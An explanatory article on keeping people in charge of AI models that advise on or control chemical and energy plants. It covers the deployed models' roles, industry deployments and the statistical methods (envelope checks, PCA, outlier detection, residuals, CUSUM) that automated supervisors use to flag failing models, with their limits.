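# Human oversight of AI-run industrial processes, and automated supervisors that flag failures

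## Who watches what in a plant that AI helps to run?

Human oversight of AI-run industrial processes means keeping people in charge of chemical works, gas plants, power grids and similar installations when artificial intelligence (AI) models advise on the process or adjust it themselves. Most of these models predict how the process will respond to a change, or choose the change, and are not chatbots. Engineers train them on plant records or simulations. The models can be wrong, for instance because a sensor reads inaccurately or the plant has moved into conditions that the training never covered, and a wrong output can lead to a valve opening or closing on real material. No one in a control room can check every output of a model that runs day and night. One answer is a second automated system that watches the model for signs of failure and calls a person. How well this works depends on how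 well the system detects failures, how soon it calls, what information it provides and how well the person knows the plant.

### How a plant is controlled

Control in a process plant rests on a loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature, pressure or flow. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, which is the value that the plant should hold, and moves a valve to close the gap. Then the sensor measures again. The commonest controller, which engineers call PID (proportional, integral, derivative), starts from the error e, the set point minus the measurement, and calculates the valve signal u:

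u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The Kp term responds to the present error, the Ki term to error that has built up over time, and the Kd term to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants to suit the plant. For a cooling valve, they reverse the sign so that too much heat brings more water. The formula includes no check on whether the measurement is correct, so a controller with a faulty thermometer will hold the plant steadily at the wrong temperature.

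A large plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. A network of computers, the distributed control system, runs them and shows their state on screens in a control room, where operators can change a set point or take over a loop by hand. When a reading passes a limit, an alarm alerts the operators that they need to act. If a reading crosses a more extreme limit, the safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state without waiting for anyone. This system has its own sensors, logic and valves, which engineers keep separate so that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable the protection as well. It acts only on the limits its designers set to guard against fire, explosion or release, so spoiled product and wasted energy do not trip it.

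In an invented example, raw material flows into a reactor, reacts, gives off heat and leaves as product, while water in a jacket carries the heat away. The controller holds the reactor at 180 °C by adjusting the water valve. An alarm sounds at 195 °C, and at 210 °C the safety instrumented system shuts off the feed and turns the cooling up to maximum. A hotter reactor makes more product per hour but also more by-product, and each extra degree lowers purity by about 0.1 percentage points. Customers require a purity of at least 99.0%. An AI model receives readings from a purity sensor at the outlet and adjusts the temperature set point between 175 and 188 °C to maximize output while keeping the purity reading at 99.2%.

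Now suppose the purity sensor drifts, reading 0.1 points too high after one day, 0.2 after two, and so on. The readings suggest that purity is higher than necessary, so the model raises the set point by a degree a day. After five days the reactor is at 185 °C and the screen still shows 99.2%, but the true purity is 98.7%. The product has been out of specification since the third day. The temperature controller has worked correctly throughout, the set point has stayed within its permitted range, and the reactor is ten degrees below its alarm and twenty-five below its trip. If the laboratory tests a sample only once a week, nobody on shift has any obvious reason to look for a fault.

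### Where the model sits, and what is left for the person

An AI model can have one of three roles in such a plant. As an adviser, it displays a recommendation ("raise the set point by one degree"), which the operator enters or ignores. Engineers call this open loop, because the recommendation reaches the valve only if a person enters it. Evonik, a German chemical company, and Imubit, a Houston software firm, started a pilot of this kind at a plant in Singapore (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). Their models will give operators and engineers estimates of catalyst life and let them try "what-if" scenarios within a defined operating boundary. The companies call the pilot an evaluation and leave any further deployment to a later review.

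The model in the hypothetical reactor is an optimiser that writes new set points into the control system, and ordinary controllers carry them out. The operator no longer approves each change, but still chooses the range within which the model may adjust the set points, watches the results and switches the model off if they look wrong. A model used as a direct controller replaces the PID formula and moves the valve itself. The operator then watches the process as a whole, and can hand the loop back to a conventional controller if the plant has kept one ready.

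These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. Bad advice that nobody follows doesn't affect the plant. A bad set point from an optimiser takes effect unless somebody stops it, and a direct controller may have moved the valve many times before anyone has read the screen. The adviser is therefore often the safe choice, but an operator who has accepted two hundred sound recommendations in a row may accept the next one without much thought, in which case the loop is effectively closed.

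### Deployed model, AI supervisor, human supervisor

The deployed model is the one that advises on the process or adjusts it, wherever it runs. The AI supervisor is a separate automated system that monitors the deployed model and flags signs that it is failing. The human supervisor, usually the control-room operator, is responsible for the process and has the authority to override the deployed model. In the reactor, the deployed model calls for a higher temperature, and the AI supervisor compares the rising temperature with a purity reading that should be falling but is not. The human supervisor then decides whether to distrust the sensor and return the set point to 180 °C.

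The AI supervisor does a different job from the safety instrumented system. The supervisor makes a probabilistic judgement about whether a model has become unreliable, perhaps days before any harm. The safety instrumented system compares a few measurements with fixed limits and acts at once. A plant that replaced it with an AI supervisor would lose a simple protection and depend on a more sophisticated one whose reliability is harder to prove.

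In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish "control" from "oversight", which writers on AI often use interchangeably. They define control as operational measures that prevent a failure, either beforehand or in real time, such as a cap on the set point or an operator working the valve by hand. Oversight covers policy, governance and review after the event, and serves mostly to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to prevent future ones. They class anomaly detection as passive oversight, because no person takes part until an alert arrives. They also argue that oversight of any kind prevents harm only if it leads to a control. For example, an AI supervisor that flags a drifting sensor to someone with no authority to change the set point detects the failure but does not prevent any harm.

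The distinction between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a person checking quality at the end. A manager can describe the same equipment as a machine with an overseer or as one system with a human control inside it. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management and insist only that the plant document how it supervises the system and for what purpose. That seems right for an AI supervisor too. A supervisor that can only flag failures is overseeing the process, but one that can also switch the reactor to a fallback, a simpler and trusted way of running, shares in control, and somebody must test it as a control.

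Manheim and Homewood also say that a human overseer is useful only if the person understands the system and can act before the damage is done. Fuel injection in a car engine happens too fast for a person to intervene, so engineers set the limits in advance and the machine enforces them. The reactor's set point moves one degree a day, which leaves ample time to act, and the difficulty is understanding the system. They want the overseer to know the system's inputs and outputs, its parts and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. They point out that a second reviewer can catch a slip by the first, but further review does not help when nobody knows enough to recognise the failure. A person whose job is to approve decisions that a computer has already made gives the process only "a veneer of human oversight". Even a senior operator who sees 99.2% on the screen and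 clicks "accept" is close to that position.

### The four outcomes of a warning

Any warning system, from a smoke detector to an AI supervisor, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The AI supervisor raises a flag | The AI supervisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The deployed model is failing** | Hit: the purity sensor has drifted and the operator gets a call | Miss: the sensor has drifted and the set point keeps climbing |
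| **The deployed model is working** | False alarm: the sensor is sound and the operator checks it for nothing | Correct silence: nothing is wrong and nobody loses time |

Two rates describe the detector. The hit rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trouble-free periods in which it raises a flag anyway. Neither tells the operator what he or she most wants to know, which is how likely a given flag is to be real. That depends also on how often the model fails. If b is the share of periods in which it is failing, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

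share of flags that are real = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose the reactor's model fails in 10 shifts out of 1,000, and the AI supervisor flags 90% of the bad shifts and 5% of the good ones. It will raise 9 true flags and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its flags are correct, so the operator who answers them will usually find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

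Catching failures also depends on the operator. If the detector flags 90% of failures and the operator recognises the problem in 80% of those flags, the plant catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of failures. A flag that nobody notices or believes has the same effect on the product as a missed failure. A company that reports only how often its detector is right therefore leaves out how often operators recognise the problems it flags.

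### How far deployment has gone

Almost all the public figures on AI in process plants come from firms that sell or run the systems. They show that the technology is in use, but contain much less information about what the operators do and how anyone would know that a model had begun to fail.

AI directly controls part of at least one large gas plant. At Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, the Saudi oil company Aramco runs an acid gas removal unit, which washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas with an amine solution, then uses steam to drive those gases off so that the solution can be reused. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese supplier of the plant's control system, announced in October 2025 that several AI agents now control the unit directly. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns to favour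 those that score well. They do not use language models. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated their reliability, then introduced them to the unit in three phases. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions could still be used. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade-press account, those safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact beneath the AI.

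Yokogawa reports that the unit uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, that the process is steadier, and that operators intervene manually much less often. It calls these results initial and says a detailed evaluation is still under way. It quotes a senior vice president of Aramco, who welcomes the project but doesn't confirm any figure. Neither account mentions an independent check, or explains what the operators still decide, how they would take back control of the unit, or whether a separate system watches the agents.

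The fall in manual intervention may mean that the agents run the unit well, or that operators have stopped stepping in when they should. In either case, operators get less practice at running the unit themselves. It is also unclear how well the agents can handle unfamiliar situations. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle them "to a certain extent", while Engineer Live describes agents that can adapt to scenarios outside their training, without that qualification. The qualification matters to a human supervisor because somebody has to know the agents' limits. A simulator can help to find those limits, but only for the disturbances that its builders thought to include.

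At Evonik, AI models suggest how to run a plant, and operators make the final decision. In a November 2026 article in its own magazine, the company describes COMPAS, a project of its C4 chemicals business, Evonik Oxeno, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Historical data cover only some of the possible plant states, so the team checked a simulation against real operating data and then used it to simulate more than a million operating situations from the physics and chemistry of the process. It then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine known physical laws with learned patterns. One application is separating 1-butene, a basic chemical, from a mixture of very similar molecules. A dashboard shows operators an efficient way to run the plant under current conditions.

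Evonik puts the saving at about 6% of specific steam consumption, which is steam used per unit of output. Its researchers published the method on 14 October 2026 in the journal *Chemical Engineering & Technology*. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, summarises their result as an average fall of 6% in daily steam consumption after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, with the product still within specification. The two measures differ because daily consumption also falls when a plant makes less. The result compares steam use before and after the dashboard was introduced, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving. A journal paper opens the method to outside criticism, unlike a press release, but the measurements are still the company's own.

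The saving matters for oversight because it comes from reducing the plant's safety margin. Evonik explains that such plants traditionally use more energy than strictly necessary so that the product meets its specification whatever happens. The models find operating points closer to the limit, which leaves less room for mistakes, including small errors by the models themselves. For now, an operator reviews each recommendation before acting on it. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system. If the plants adopt it, the adviser becomes an optimiser, and operators will check changes after they are made instead of before. Imubit, Evonik's partner in Singapore, describes the same progression in its products, from open-loop insight to what it calls "governed automation".

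Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an AI assistant that warns control-room operators of trouble before the ordinary alarm would sound. The assistant, made by the American control-systems company Honeywell, uses language models to analyse a site's historical data together with live readings. In pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. The operators decide what to do and carry out the correction. Five minutes can be very valuable in a control room, but the average covers only warnings that proved correct. The article does not report how many warnings were false or how many incidents the assistant failed to predict, and it mentions no independent test. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the assistant lightens an operator's load or adds to it. The assistant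 monitors the process rather than another model, and because it is itself a deployed model, a plant that relied on it would need some way to notice when its predictions had become unreliable.

Suppliers are cautious, for now, about how far automation will go. Gerhard Koch, a vice president of Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that human operators must retain final authority and be able to trace and verify every decision, and that fully autonomous operation remains a long-term vision. His company sells such systems, but his account does not exaggerate what they can do. His main example is Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. The operating company, Aker BP, plans to start production there in 2027 and to run three platforms from a control room on land in Stavanger. Two of them will normally have nobody on board. This changes what final authority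 means in practice, because an operator who doubts a sensor there cannot send a colleague to check the gauge.

The closest thing to a view across industries is a study from a public body, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). It reports 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors overseen by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE staff contributed examples they knew of, and 150 came from an anonymous online survey that ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn. An automatic classifier sorted the descriptions and put 21.0%, about 52 cases, under control of plant or equipment. Construction, logistics and manufacturing dominate that category, which includes quarry vehicles, warehouse robots and drones as well as chemical processes. Health and safety management,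 largely the drafting of documents such as risk assessments, made up 25.9% of all cases, and a third fell under "other". The researchers checked a sample of 100 cases and found that the classifier had sorted 84% correctly.

The collection is more useful as a record of what practitioners do and worry about than as evidence of how common AI control is, which it does not measure. People who answer a survey about AI on LinkedIn are not a random sample of British industry, and the respondents described their own uses. For anonymous entries, the researchers could only infer further detail from what the respondent had typed. In one group of uses, models set fill-level limits in process plant and monitor for overpressure, which is close to the work that separate protective systems normally do. For between 6% and 11% of the uses in the broad categories, respondents did not know what kind of AI technology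 they had.

Their worries included workers relying too much on the AI and losing their own skill, operators starting to ignore warnings that come too often, and systems responding badly outside the conditions they were trained on. As safeguards, they named human approval of safety-critical outputs, backup protection that contains no AI, continuous checks on the model's performance, and automatic shutdown or fallback when errors appear. Some also reported independent validation by a third party, which Chambers and colleagues note was sometimes an outside company and sometimes another part of the same firm.

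## How can an automated supervisor tell that a deployed model is failing?

The most direct way to check a model is to compare its outputs with the right answers, but in a process plant those answers often come late and sometimes never come. The laboratory in the reactor example measures true purity once a week, so a sensor that begins to drift the day after a sample can give the deployed model wrong readings for six days before the next one. Some answers can never be measured, such as how much the plant would have produced at a set point the model did not choose. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, give two reasons why early monitoring methods that worked on curated test data often failed in service: the right answers were not known, and real inputs are messier than test data.

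An automated supervisor gets little help from the model itself, because a trained model usually returns a number even when its input is corrupted, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, give the example of a data feed that changes from feet to yards. They interviewed 13 practitioners from fields such as finance, health care and online retail, one of whom described using shifts in a model's predictions as a proxy for its performance. An AI supervisor in a plant also has to rely on proxies, but any proxy can change while the model is still right or stay the same while the model is wrong.

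### Checking the operating envelope

The simplest AI supervisor compares each input with the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which engineers have shown that the model works. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe one for a Renault factory, where a model classifies photographs of welds on rear axles. The researchers worked with Renault's staff to pick the two conditions that affected the model most, image brightness and blur. They ran the model on altered images to find the brightness and blur levels at which its performance dropped sharply, then wrote rules that raise an alarm when an image passes those levels. The rules don't need access to the model's internals.

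LNE, a French testing institute, evaluated the rules on 11,000 randomly selected images. The rules caught between 90% and 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation, depending on its type, but only 68% to 79% of the alarms were correct. Kaakai and Raffi accept that false alarms are still too frequent, and the proportion could be much higher on a real production line if degraded images are rarer there. They do not report what share of the test images was degraded. If it was half, the weakest result (90% caught, 68% of alarms correct) implies that the rules also flagged about 42% of the acceptable images. On a line where one image in a hundred is degraded, only about 2% of the alarms would then be correct. LNE scored the alarms against image quality, not against the weld model's mistakes, so the test does not show how many wrong classifications the rules would have prevented.

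Range checks catch a dead sensor, a wrong unit or a feedstock unlike any in the training data. They would flag nothing in the reactor, because each value on its own is within its normal range.

### Readings that no longer fit together

The reactor's combination of a higher temperature and an unchanged purity reading is odd. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for detecting such broken relationships among dozens of measurements at once.

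Engineers first collect records of normal operation and rescale each measurement to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculate the directions in which the measurements vary together most strongly, keep the first few, and write them as the columns of a matrix P. A diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each direction. For a new set of rescaled readings z, the supervisor calculates

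t = Pᵀz

T² = tᵀ Λ⁻¹ t

SPE = ‖z − Pt‖²

The scores t give the plant's position along the retained directions. Hotelling's T² measures how far that position is from normal and gives more weight to directions that normally vary little. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) measures the part of the readings that the retained directions cannot reproduce.

An example with two measurements shows the difference. Suppose that reactor temperature and purity have a correlation of −0.9, and that engineers keep one direction, along which temperature rises as purity falls. The variance is 1.9 along this direction and 0.1 across it. If the temperature rises by 3 standard deviations and purity really falls by 3, T² is 9.5, above its 99% limit of about 6.6, while SPE is zero. The plant is far from its usual state, but temperature and purity are still related as they were in past records. If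 the temperature rises by 2 standard deviations and the purity reading does not change, as with the drifting sensor, T² is only 1.1, but SPE is 2.0, about three times its limit of 0.7. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019), a study of building ventilation and air conditioning, also treats SPE as the usual indicator of a fault, but combines the two statistics into one index for sensor faults because they sometimes give conflicting results.

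*OperAItor* (2026), a framework for keeping chemical processes running through faults, uses PCA in this way on 42 quantities, including 34 process measurements and the outputs of controllers. The controller outputs matter because a control loop can hide a fault by compensating for it. The measured value stays on target while the valve, or in the reactor the set point, moves further and further. The monitor confirms a fault only when T² or SPE has exceeded its 99th-percentile limit for three samples in a row. It also ranks the measurements by how much each contributed, which gives a person somewhere to start looking. If successive samples were independent, a statistic that exceeds its limit 1% of the time by chance would do so three times in a row only once in a million. But plant readings a few minutes apart resemble each other, so false alarms are more likely than that.

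PCA misses faults that follow the usual correlations, and it can treat a fault as normal if the training records contained it. It also flags harmless changes, such as a new catalyst that alters the relation between temperature and purity. Slow faults are hard to detect because basic PCA evaluates each moment separately. Dynamic PCA adds earlier readings to the calculation, but according to *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020), it did not significantly improve the detection of faults in their early stages.

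### Inputs unlike those the network has learned

A photograph has too many pixels for engineers to set limits on each, and PCA on raw images is often a poor guide to what matters in them. But a neural network reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers, called features, before giving its answer. If an input's features differ from those of every training example, the input is probably of a kind the network has not learned.

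Banf and Steinhagen (2022), in *Supervising The Supervisor*, built a monitor on this principle for models that inspect steel surfaces. They were concerned with one error in particular, a new type of defect that the model passes as sound. Their monitor reads the features from the network's last layer but one and compares them with those of sound training examples by means of an isolation forest. This method splits the training examples at random, again and again, until each stands alone. Unusual examples need few splits. The score is

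s = 2^(−E(h)/c(m))

where E(h) is the average number of splits needed to isolate the example and c(m) is a constant that depends on the number of training examples m. A score near 1 indicates an outlier and a score around 0.5 a normal example. The monitor flags a part that the model has passed as sound if its score is more than 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median of the sound training examples. (The median absolute deviation is a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect.)

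The experiments used two public collections of photographs of hot-rolled steel, one with 1,800 images of six defect types and the other with 1,360 images of seven. Neither contained sound steel, so in each trial one defect type was labelled "sound" and another "defect". The model learned to tell the two apart with at least 98% accuracy. Banf and Steinhagen then showed it images of the remaining types, which it had never seen, and it classified between 31% and 82% of these images as sound. The monitor caught an average of 95% of these errors in the five trials on the first collection and 82% in the five on the second.

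Detection rates in individual trials ranged from 49% to 100%. In the worst trial, the model passed 65 of every 100 unfamiliar defects and the monitor caught about half of those, so about 33 went through with no flag. Banf and Steinhagen do not report how often the monitor flagged parts that the model had rightly passed, so a plant cannot estimate how many useless inspections it would cause. False alarms may be a problem, because in all five trials on the first collection, the scores of new "sound" images already differed significantly from those of the training images, although unfamiliar defects differed more. Detection was typically poor with 8 features and good with 1,024, while the inspection model performed about equally well with either. Good accuracy in a deployed model is therefore no evidence that its features will work well for a supervisor.

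Other designs use different measures of unfamiliarity. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023) recommends two that need very little computing. One is the probability that a classifier gives to its preferred answer. The other, for models without such a probability, is a distance between the features of the new input and those of the training data. Mascha (2023), in *VMLC*, describes a system that has inspected laser welds on a live production line at the lighting company Osram for over a year. It trains a second network to reconstruct each image from a compressed version. The network reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error shows how far an image departs from the training data. An error beyond the 97th percentile sends the image to a person, which means that about 3% of images like those in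 the training set would also be sent. A rise in the average error over a batch of images points to a change in the camera or the process.

A model can give the right output for an unfamiliar input. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish a change that affects only the inputs, such as different lighting, from one that alters the right answers, such as a new class of defect. A well-trained model should cope with the first, so a supervisor that flags it will raise many false alarms. They therefore propose also showing operators information about the model's internal workings before they decide whether a flag indicates a failure. Missing a real failure is the worse error in the reactor, where a supervisor that looks for unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag a purity reading of 99.2%, which is about the most familiar input the model could receive.

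### Comparing the model with something else

A supervisor can also compare predictions from an ensemble, a group of models that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The predictions tend to agree where training data were plentiful and spread out where data were scarce, because each model fills the gap differently. If five models predict purities of 98.2, 98.4, 98.5, 98.7 and 98.9% for a reactor at 187 °C, their standard deviation is about 0.27 percentage points, more than the margin between the usual target and the customer's limit. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021) gives the general rule for supervisors of this type, which is to accept an input if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise treat the output as unsafe. Disagreement is a good sign that the predictions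 are unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because models that learned from the same faulty records or receive the same faulty reading can all be wrong together.

A physical model gives a more independent opinion. It may be a single equation, such as the balance between what flows into a tank and what the tank holds, or a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant and receives its live data. The supervisor subtracts the prediction from the measurement and watches the difference, called the residual. In the reactor, the equation is

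predicted purity = 99.2 − 0.1 × (temperature − 180)

After five days the reactor is at 185 °C, the equation predicts 98.7%, and the sensor reads 99.2%. The residual of 0.5 points shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The sensor may have drifted, or a new catalyst may have made the equation obsolete. An extra laboratory sample would show which happened.

The fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 involved no AI, but it shows the value of comparing related measurements. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at 550 cubic metres an hour when the reading on the level gauge stopped changing at about 3 a.m. By 5.20 a.m., when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had gone in without any change on the gauge. Comparing inflow with level would have revealed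 the fault long before the tank overflowed. The gauging system could make a similar check. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that operators could enter the intended movement of a tank and set an alarm for any discrepancy with the measured movement. The function appears not to have been set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and the operators had not been using it as they should.

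### Adding up small deviations

A residual still needs a rule that decides when it is too large. The usual first choice is a limit of three standard deviations, which ignores everything except the latest value. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S of the residuals r after subtracting a small allowance k from each:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + r − k)

The supervisor raises a flag when the running total S reaches a threshold h. The allowance absorbs ordinary noise, and S returns to zero whenever the residuals stay small for long enough, but a persistent deviation keeps adding to S.

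Suppose the supervisor calculates one residual an hour, and the residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.083 percentage points. The sensor's drift of 0.1 points a day is then 0.05 standard deviations an hour. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no noise, the two tests progress as follows.

| Hours since the drift began | True purity | Residual (limit 3) | Cumulative sum (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
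| 10 | 99.16% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 99.12% | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| 24 | 99.10% | 1.2 | 5.25: flag |
| 48 | 99.00% | 2.4 | already flagged |
| 60 | 98.95% | 3.0: flag | already flagged |

For the first ten hours the residual is no larger than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. The excess then grows every hour, and the cumulative-sum test trips at hour 24, while the product is still within specification. The residual reaches the three-sigma limit at hour 60, twelve hours after the product reaches the customer's limit of 99.0%.

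Noise narrows the gap between the two tests, because with random scatter on top of the drift, a single residual is likely to cross the three-sigma limit well before hour 60. If the noise is independent from hour to hour and follows a normal distribution, half of all such drifts would trip the simple test by hour 31. The cumulative-sum test would also trip some hours before or after hour 24. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, three-sigma limits on both sides produce a false alarm about once in every 370 observations, or roughly every fifteen days for hourly data. Engineers also consider false alarms when they choose k and h. As the statistics company SAS explains in its documentation, the average time to a signal should be long when the process is on target and short when it has shifted.

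The cumulative-sum test is slow to detect constant errors smaller than its allowance. If a sensor settles at a constant error of 0.4 units, the test will probably miss it for a very long time, because the allowance of 0.5 cancels the error. A smaller allowance would catch it but would also let more noise into the total.

### When the supervisor shares the fault

Both tests assumed that the predicted purity came from the temperature and owed nothing to the purity sensor. Now suppose that engineers recalibrate the digital twin to the purity sensor every hour, which seems a sensible way to keep it accurate. The sensor's error then enters both sides of the subtraction:

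residual = (true purity + error) − (true purity + error) = 0

The residual is at most 0.05 units, which is the drift since the last recalibration. That is far below 3, and it is also below the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum stays at zero. If we again ignore noise, neither test trips after 24 hours, 60 hours or a year. No choice of threshold solves this, because the residual contains almost no information about the fault.

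At Buncefield the warnings failed for the same reason. A diagram of the accident by the Joint Research Centre shows that the tank's alarms took their signal from the gauge that had stuck. *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop filling automatically. The switch did not share the gauge's fault, but it was in the wrong position and failed separately.

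Kaakai and Raffi's design principle is that a monitor and the model it checks should have no failure in common that could endanger safety. Shared sensors are only one possible cause of such failures. Evonik's models learned from a simulation of its separation plant, and a supervisor that used the same simulation as its reference would repeat any error in it. Banf and Steinhagen's monitor takes its features from the network it checks, so it would miss a new defect if the network gave that defect the same features as sound steel. Even a second purity sensor may offer little protection if both sensors draw from the same blocked sample line.

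An independent estimate of purity is worth using even if it is less precise, because tests on the more precise estimate that depends on the purity sensor never detect this drift. If the only independent estimate is twice as noisy, the drift is 0.025 standard deviations of the noise per hour. Ignoring random fluctuations, the three-sigma test then trips after 120 hours, but the cumulative-sum test trips after 40, before the product reaches its limit at hour 48.

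### How slow can a drift be and still cause a flag?

In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested how the speed of a drift affects its detection. The experiments used four simulated walking robots, each controlled by a program trained through reinforcement learning. For each robot, Hong trained a second network to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the chosen action. A rise in the prediction error signalled trouble. Each test ran for 1,000 steps, and after the first 300 Hong added an error to the velocity readings that either grew steadily or rose and fell in a cycle. Hong tested 16 intensities, with 80 runs for each condition, and used three families of detector, based on the average prediction error, its variance, or its position relative to normal values.

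When errors grew steadily, each detector almost always flagged drifts faster than a sharp threshold and almost never flagged slower ones. For one robot, the threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step depending on the settings of a single type of detector. A larger prediction network reduced the normal prediction error but hardly changed the threshold, because the detector measures errors relative to their usual spread. Hong could predict the threshold from the detector's settings fairly well within one robot but poorly across robots. This suggests that plant engineers have to measure the slowest detectable drift on their own process rather than rely on a supplier's tests elsewhere.

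None of the detectors responded to the cyclic errors. Hong explains that positive and negative deviations cancel, and concludes that no monitor based on prediction error can detect such errors. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Hong tested only one cycle length, 100 steps, and the cyclic error never exceeded its nominal intensity, whereas a steady drift of the same nominal intensity grew to 700 times that value by the end of a run. The network also predicted each reading from the one before it, which in a slow cycle contains nearly the same error, so the reference may have shared the fault here too.

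A one-legged hopping robot often fell before any detector had enough evidence to flag the drift. At one drift intensity, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50. The robot was already unstable and fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift. Still, the result shows a limit of slow tests such as cumulative sums. They suit a reactor whose temperature drifts by a degree a day, but in a process that can become dangerous within seconds, the safety instrumented system has to act first.

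Hong also reports that a cumulative-sum test raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, and calls the method unsuitable for this task. The test does much better in the worked example because the residuals there have constant spread and each hour is independent of the last. The robots' prediction errors did not behave like that, and not all plant residuals do. Hong gives no settings for the test, so it is unclear how much better tuning would have helped. Still, engineers should check how residuals behave over months of normal operation before they rely on textbook values of k and h. The study covers simulated robots with artificial errors, so its numbers do not transfer to a chemical plant.

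### One wrong answer or many

A supervisor that flagged every doubtful output would be impractical. Kaakai and Raffi note that machine learning models rarely exceed 99% accuracy, so an average of one wrong output in a hundred is normal. In their experience, a single wrong output seldom causes an accident, because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single failure is enough to cause one. They worry about a model that keeps getting an answer wrong, because a second failure elsewhere is then more likely to happen while the first continues.

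The longer a model error lasts, the more likely it is that another protection will fail during it. Suppose that another protection in the plant, such as an operator's manual check, fails at random about once in 1,000 hours. The chance that it fails during a model error is about 0.1% if the error lasts one hour and about 11% if it lasts five days. This argument holds only if no single failure is dangerous. It therefore fits an adviser or a slow optimiser better than a direct controller, which might do damage with one wrong valve movement if nothing limits it.

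Kaakai and Raffi propose monitoring on three timescales. One monitor checks whether the current input or output is within bounds. A second checks the recent past for patterns that can't be seen in a single value, such as an output that has begun to oscillate. A third projects the current trend to check whether it will soon cross a limit. Only the first monitor had been tested in the Renault project when they published.

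Projections of when a process will reach a limit can be misleading. *OperAItor* includes a simple one, which divides the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. For the reactor at 185 °C, rising by a degree a day, it would predict that the 195 °C alarm will sound in ten days. But the model is not allowed to raise the set point above 188 °C, so the alarm would never sound, while impure product continued to leave the plant. *OperAItor* describes its projection as a short-term diagnostic aid, not a validated prediction.

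Waiting for a failure to persist before raising an alarm prevents many false alarms, but it uses time the operator may need. Waiting for three samples is a negligible delay if they arrive three minutes apart, but a serious one if a laboratory supplies them once a week. How long a supervisor should wait before calling a person depends on how much harm false alarms and late alarms would each do.

### Testing the supervisor

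An AI supervisor can also fail, and real failures of the deployed model are too rare to test it on. Engineers therefore inject faults by deliberately corrupting data or disturbing a simulated plant, and record whether the supervisor reacts. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) reports a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, both counted over individual samples. One of its tests adds an error that grows by 0.01 with each sample and reaches 3 after 300 samples. In a test like this, the hit rate partly measures delay, since every method misses the first few samples, when the error is close to zero. The number of hours before the first flag would be more useful to plant operators.

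Much of this research uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured and manipulated variables. The faults listed in *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) include sudden changes in feed and cooling-water temperature, random variation in feed composition, a slow drift in the reaction and a sticking valve. The variety matters because a method that catches sudden changes may miss slow drifts. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* reports that several studies have found three of the faults unobservable or hard to diagnose. Two involve the temperature of one feed, and the third is a sticking cooling valve. A method can miss these three and still have a good average score across all the faults.

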